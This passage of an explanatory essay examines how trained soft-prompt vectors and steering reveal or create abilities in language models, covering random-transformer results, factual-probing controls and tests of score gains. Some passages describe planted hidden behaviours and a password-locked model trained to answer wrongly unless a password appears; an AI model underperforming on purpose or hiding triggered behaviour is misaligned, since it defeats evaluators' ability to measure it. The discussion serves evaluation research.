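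Zhong and Andreas (2024), in *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers*, showed how much random layers can do. They froze the middle of two-layer transformers at their random starting weights and trained only the embeddings and the output matrix. The table shows accuracy on four tasks when they trained both and when they trained only one.

| Task | Embeddings and output matrix | Embeddings only | Output matrix only |
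|---|---|---|---|
| Addition modulo 199, new problems | 100% | 1.2% | 0.4% |
| Recalling the value paired with a marker | 100% | 100% | 17.7% |
| Adding ten-digit numbers | 100% | 100% | 27.3% |
| Checking whether brackets balance | 100% | 100% | 92.3% |

Training only the embeddings is closer to using a soft prompt, but much more powerful. It changes the vector for every token and every position, so the first layer receives the whole question as embeddings trained for those random weights, whereas a soft prompt adds a few vectors and leaves the question's embeddings unchanged. The restriction Petrov and colleagues found doesn't apply to Zhong and Andreas's method, because changing the embeddings of the content also changes how its positions attend to one another.

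Zhong and Andreas conclude that random transformers already contain these algorithms and that training the embeddings only makes them accessible. But if random weights "hold" ten-digit addition, saying that a trained model holds an ability tells us little about what it learned. Facts seem to be different, because the partly frozen model memorised 4.53% of a set of arbitrary associations, while a fully trained one memorised 80.54%.

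Training on text gave the model an ability to the extent that vectors elicit better performance from it than from an untrained model of the same design. It also matters how far the behaviour extends beyond the vectors' training data. In *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning*, six trained vectors made an untrained transformer predict coin tosses almost optimally for 50 tosses, the length used to train the vectors, but its predictions then quickly got worse. A trained transformer with a soft prompt for an easier coin task stayed close to optimal for 200 tosses.

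### How a network works, or how it can be made to work

The same disagreement arises over steering. Critics compare the network to a computer program, whose output is explained by the code that ran. Code that would have run if someone had altered the memory is irrelevant. They argue that steering with a vector that text never produces likewise shows only how the network can be made to work, which doesn't explain how it normally works.

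Defenders of the method reply that an experimenter can search without targeting a particular behaviour, by training a vector in an early layer to change later activations as much as possible and then observing what the model does. Because the training objective doesn't specify the resulting behaviour, the training is less likely to have created it. In small experiments, such searches recovered behaviours that researchers had planted in a model, whereas random vectors of the same length mostly just made the model rephrase its usual answer.

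Critics are right that mechanisms inactive on ordinary text don't explain a model's ordinary output, but elicitation often aims to find such mechanisms. A planted behaviour that appears only in rare situations leaves little trace in activations from ordinary text, so a search restricted to those activations could miss it. Recovering planted behaviours with these vectors shows that some of the behaviour they elicit was already in the model, but not that all of it was.

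One suggested compromise is to look for text that has the same effect as the vector. Critics object that searching over tokens is also very flexible, and the garbled "evil twins" of ordinary prompts support this objection. Text that people might write is much better evidence about normal processing than a string of fragments.

### Testing a higher score

Suppose a model correctly answers 40% of a set of four-option chemistry questions, and training a 20-vector soft prompt on 800 of the questions raises its score to 70%. Several controls can help show whether the model contained more chemistry knowledge than its original score indicated.

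The most basic control is to test the vectors on questions that were not used to train them. If the score is still about 40%, the vectors have probably stored answers. Each four-option answer takes two bits, so 800 answers take 1,600 bits. That is less than the information gain measured for a single crammed vector, so the vectors have room to store them all. A score near 70% would rule out simple storage, but the vectors may still encode a shortcut, such as choosing the longest option.

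In *Factual Probing Is [MASK]*, Zhong, Friedman and Chen (2021) found that such shortcuts exist even where they seem impossible. They trained vectors to draw facts out of BERT, an older language model, and tested them on facts about other people and things. A simple word-counting classifier fitted to the same training facts got 24.6% of the test facts right, even though knowing where Dante was born, for example, shouldn't help predict where John Donne was born. The classifier had learned, among other things, that anything with "football" in its name probably belongs to FIFA.

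Training equally many vectors for a copy of the model with random weights shows how much such patterns contribute to the score. If the copy scored 45% on unseen chemistry questions, where guessing gives 25%, much of the real model's improvement might not require hidden knowledge. If the copy stayed at 25%, the improvement would depend on the trained weights, although they might contribute skill in reading questions rather than knowledge of chemistry. When Zhong and colleagues ran this control, their vectors got a random BERT to answer some factual queries correctly, mostly by making it always give the most common answer.

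A random network is also harder to optimise, so this control can underestimate what the vectors could learn. Zhong and colleagues therefore also trained all the weights of reinitialised networks on the facts. They called a test fact easy if one of these networks or the word-counting classifier could predict it, and hard otherwise.

| Prompt | All facts | Easy facts | Hard facts |
|---|---|---|---|
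| Written by hand | 31.1% | 41.5% | 24.3% |
| Trained vectors | 48.6% | 75.6% | 33.0% |

The improvement of 8.7 points on hard facts is the best evidence here that BERT contained more factual knowledge than the written prompts elicited. It accounts for only a little over a third of the total improvement, since hard facts made up 69% of the test. Zhong and colleagues add that some hard facts might still be predictable from the training data in ways they didn't try. *Give Me the Facts!* (2023), a survey of such tests, also calls it unclear whether the improvement comes from optimised prompts leaking new knowledge into the model.

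Shuffling the correct answers among the 800 training questions separates the effect of learning the answer format from that of learning the content. Vectors trained on shuffled answers can learn that the reply should be a single letter, but not any chemistry. If they raised the score on unseen questions from 40% to 55%, half of the original improvement could come from answering in the right format. If they scored highly on the shuffled training questions, that would show they can memorise that many answers.

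The experimenter can also repeat the training with one vector instead of 20. If one vector produces most of the improvement on unseen questions, the ability is probably close to the model's normal behaviour. If performance improves steadily up to hundreds of vectors, as in Nordby's chess task, it is more likely that the vectors are supplying the behaviour piece by piece. Because even one vector can hold so much information, the experimenter needs to run the same series of tests on the random copy for comparison.

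A written replacement such as "Work out each option before choosing a letter" contains no chemistry, so it would be strong evidence if it also scored near 70%. Automatically optimised text is less convincing. In Zhong and colleagues' study, one such prompt made BERT answer "bishop" to every question about which position someone had held.

If trained vectors outperform every text of the same length, a longer text may still match them. In the coin experiments, six trained vectors outperformed all 64 possible sequences of six tosses at preparing a network for a coin that lands heads 20% of the time. A longer sequence of ordinary tokens can do better than those 64. An ideal predictor that starts with no preference estimates the chance of heads as (heads + 1)/(tosses + 2). This gives 25% after one head in six tosses but 20.6% after 20 heads in 100, and further tosses then change the estimate only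 slowly.

Lastly, the experimenter should run the soft prompt on unrelated tests, such as translation and history. If those scores hold steady, the effect is specific to chemistry. If they rise too, the vectors have probably improved something general, such as the format of the answers. A sharp fall, like the one crammed vectors caused on HellaSwag, would suggest that the vectors elicit answers while disrupting normal processing. The model might still have known the chemistry, but its behaviour with the soft prompt would be a poor guide to how it normally works.

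### What a failed search shows

Nordby argues that if a model was trained by gradient descent, gradient descent on its inputs can reveal how it works. Petrov and colleagues suggest that if a model still fails at a task when given a prefix trained for it, the model probably lacks one of the skills the task needs. This was true in their toy models, but they had chosen the training tasks and so knew which skills to expect.

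A search can fail for reasons unrelated to the model's abilities. Zhong and colleagues found that AutoPrompt, a method that searches over real tokens, got no facts right in the random BERT, while trained vectors got some right in the same network. Someone who had tried only AutoPrompt would have wrongly concluded that no input could make the network produce correct answers. Training vectors can also fail if it stops too early or starts from a poor initial point.

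A failed search is stronger evidence that a model lacks an ability if the same method succeeds on a model known to have it. For the chemistry example, one could take a model that does well on the questions, train it to give wrong answers unless the prompt contains a password, and then search for vectors without using the password. If the search restores that model's high score but finds nothing in the model under study, the model under study probably lacks the ability. If the search fails on both, we learn little about either.

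Even a well-tested failure to elicit an ability with vectors is evidence only about what inputs can do, and very little fine-tuning may still be enough to add the ability. Petrov and colleagues' prefix failed at counting repeated digits, but a small change to the weights with the same number of trainable values reached 92% accuracy.

### What the model would do in ordinary use

Researchers can measure how often a model displays a behaviour without such vectors only by testing it on ordinary prompts. If the behaviour never appears in 3,000 randomly chosen conversations, its rate is below about 0.1% with 95% confidence (3 divided by the number of conversations). A service with a million conversations a day could still produce up to about 1,000 cases daily. Vectors can help researchers choose which behaviours to look for.

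The risk of misuse also depends on who can insert vectors. Most chat services accept only text, so their users can't elicit a behaviour that needs a soft prompt. With an open model, anyone can supply the vectors, and it may be enough to know that the weights and vectors together produce the behaviour. Whether the weights already held the ability still affects how much the model adds to what a person could do without it, because someone who can train vectors to contain dangerous knowledge must already have the data that teaches it.
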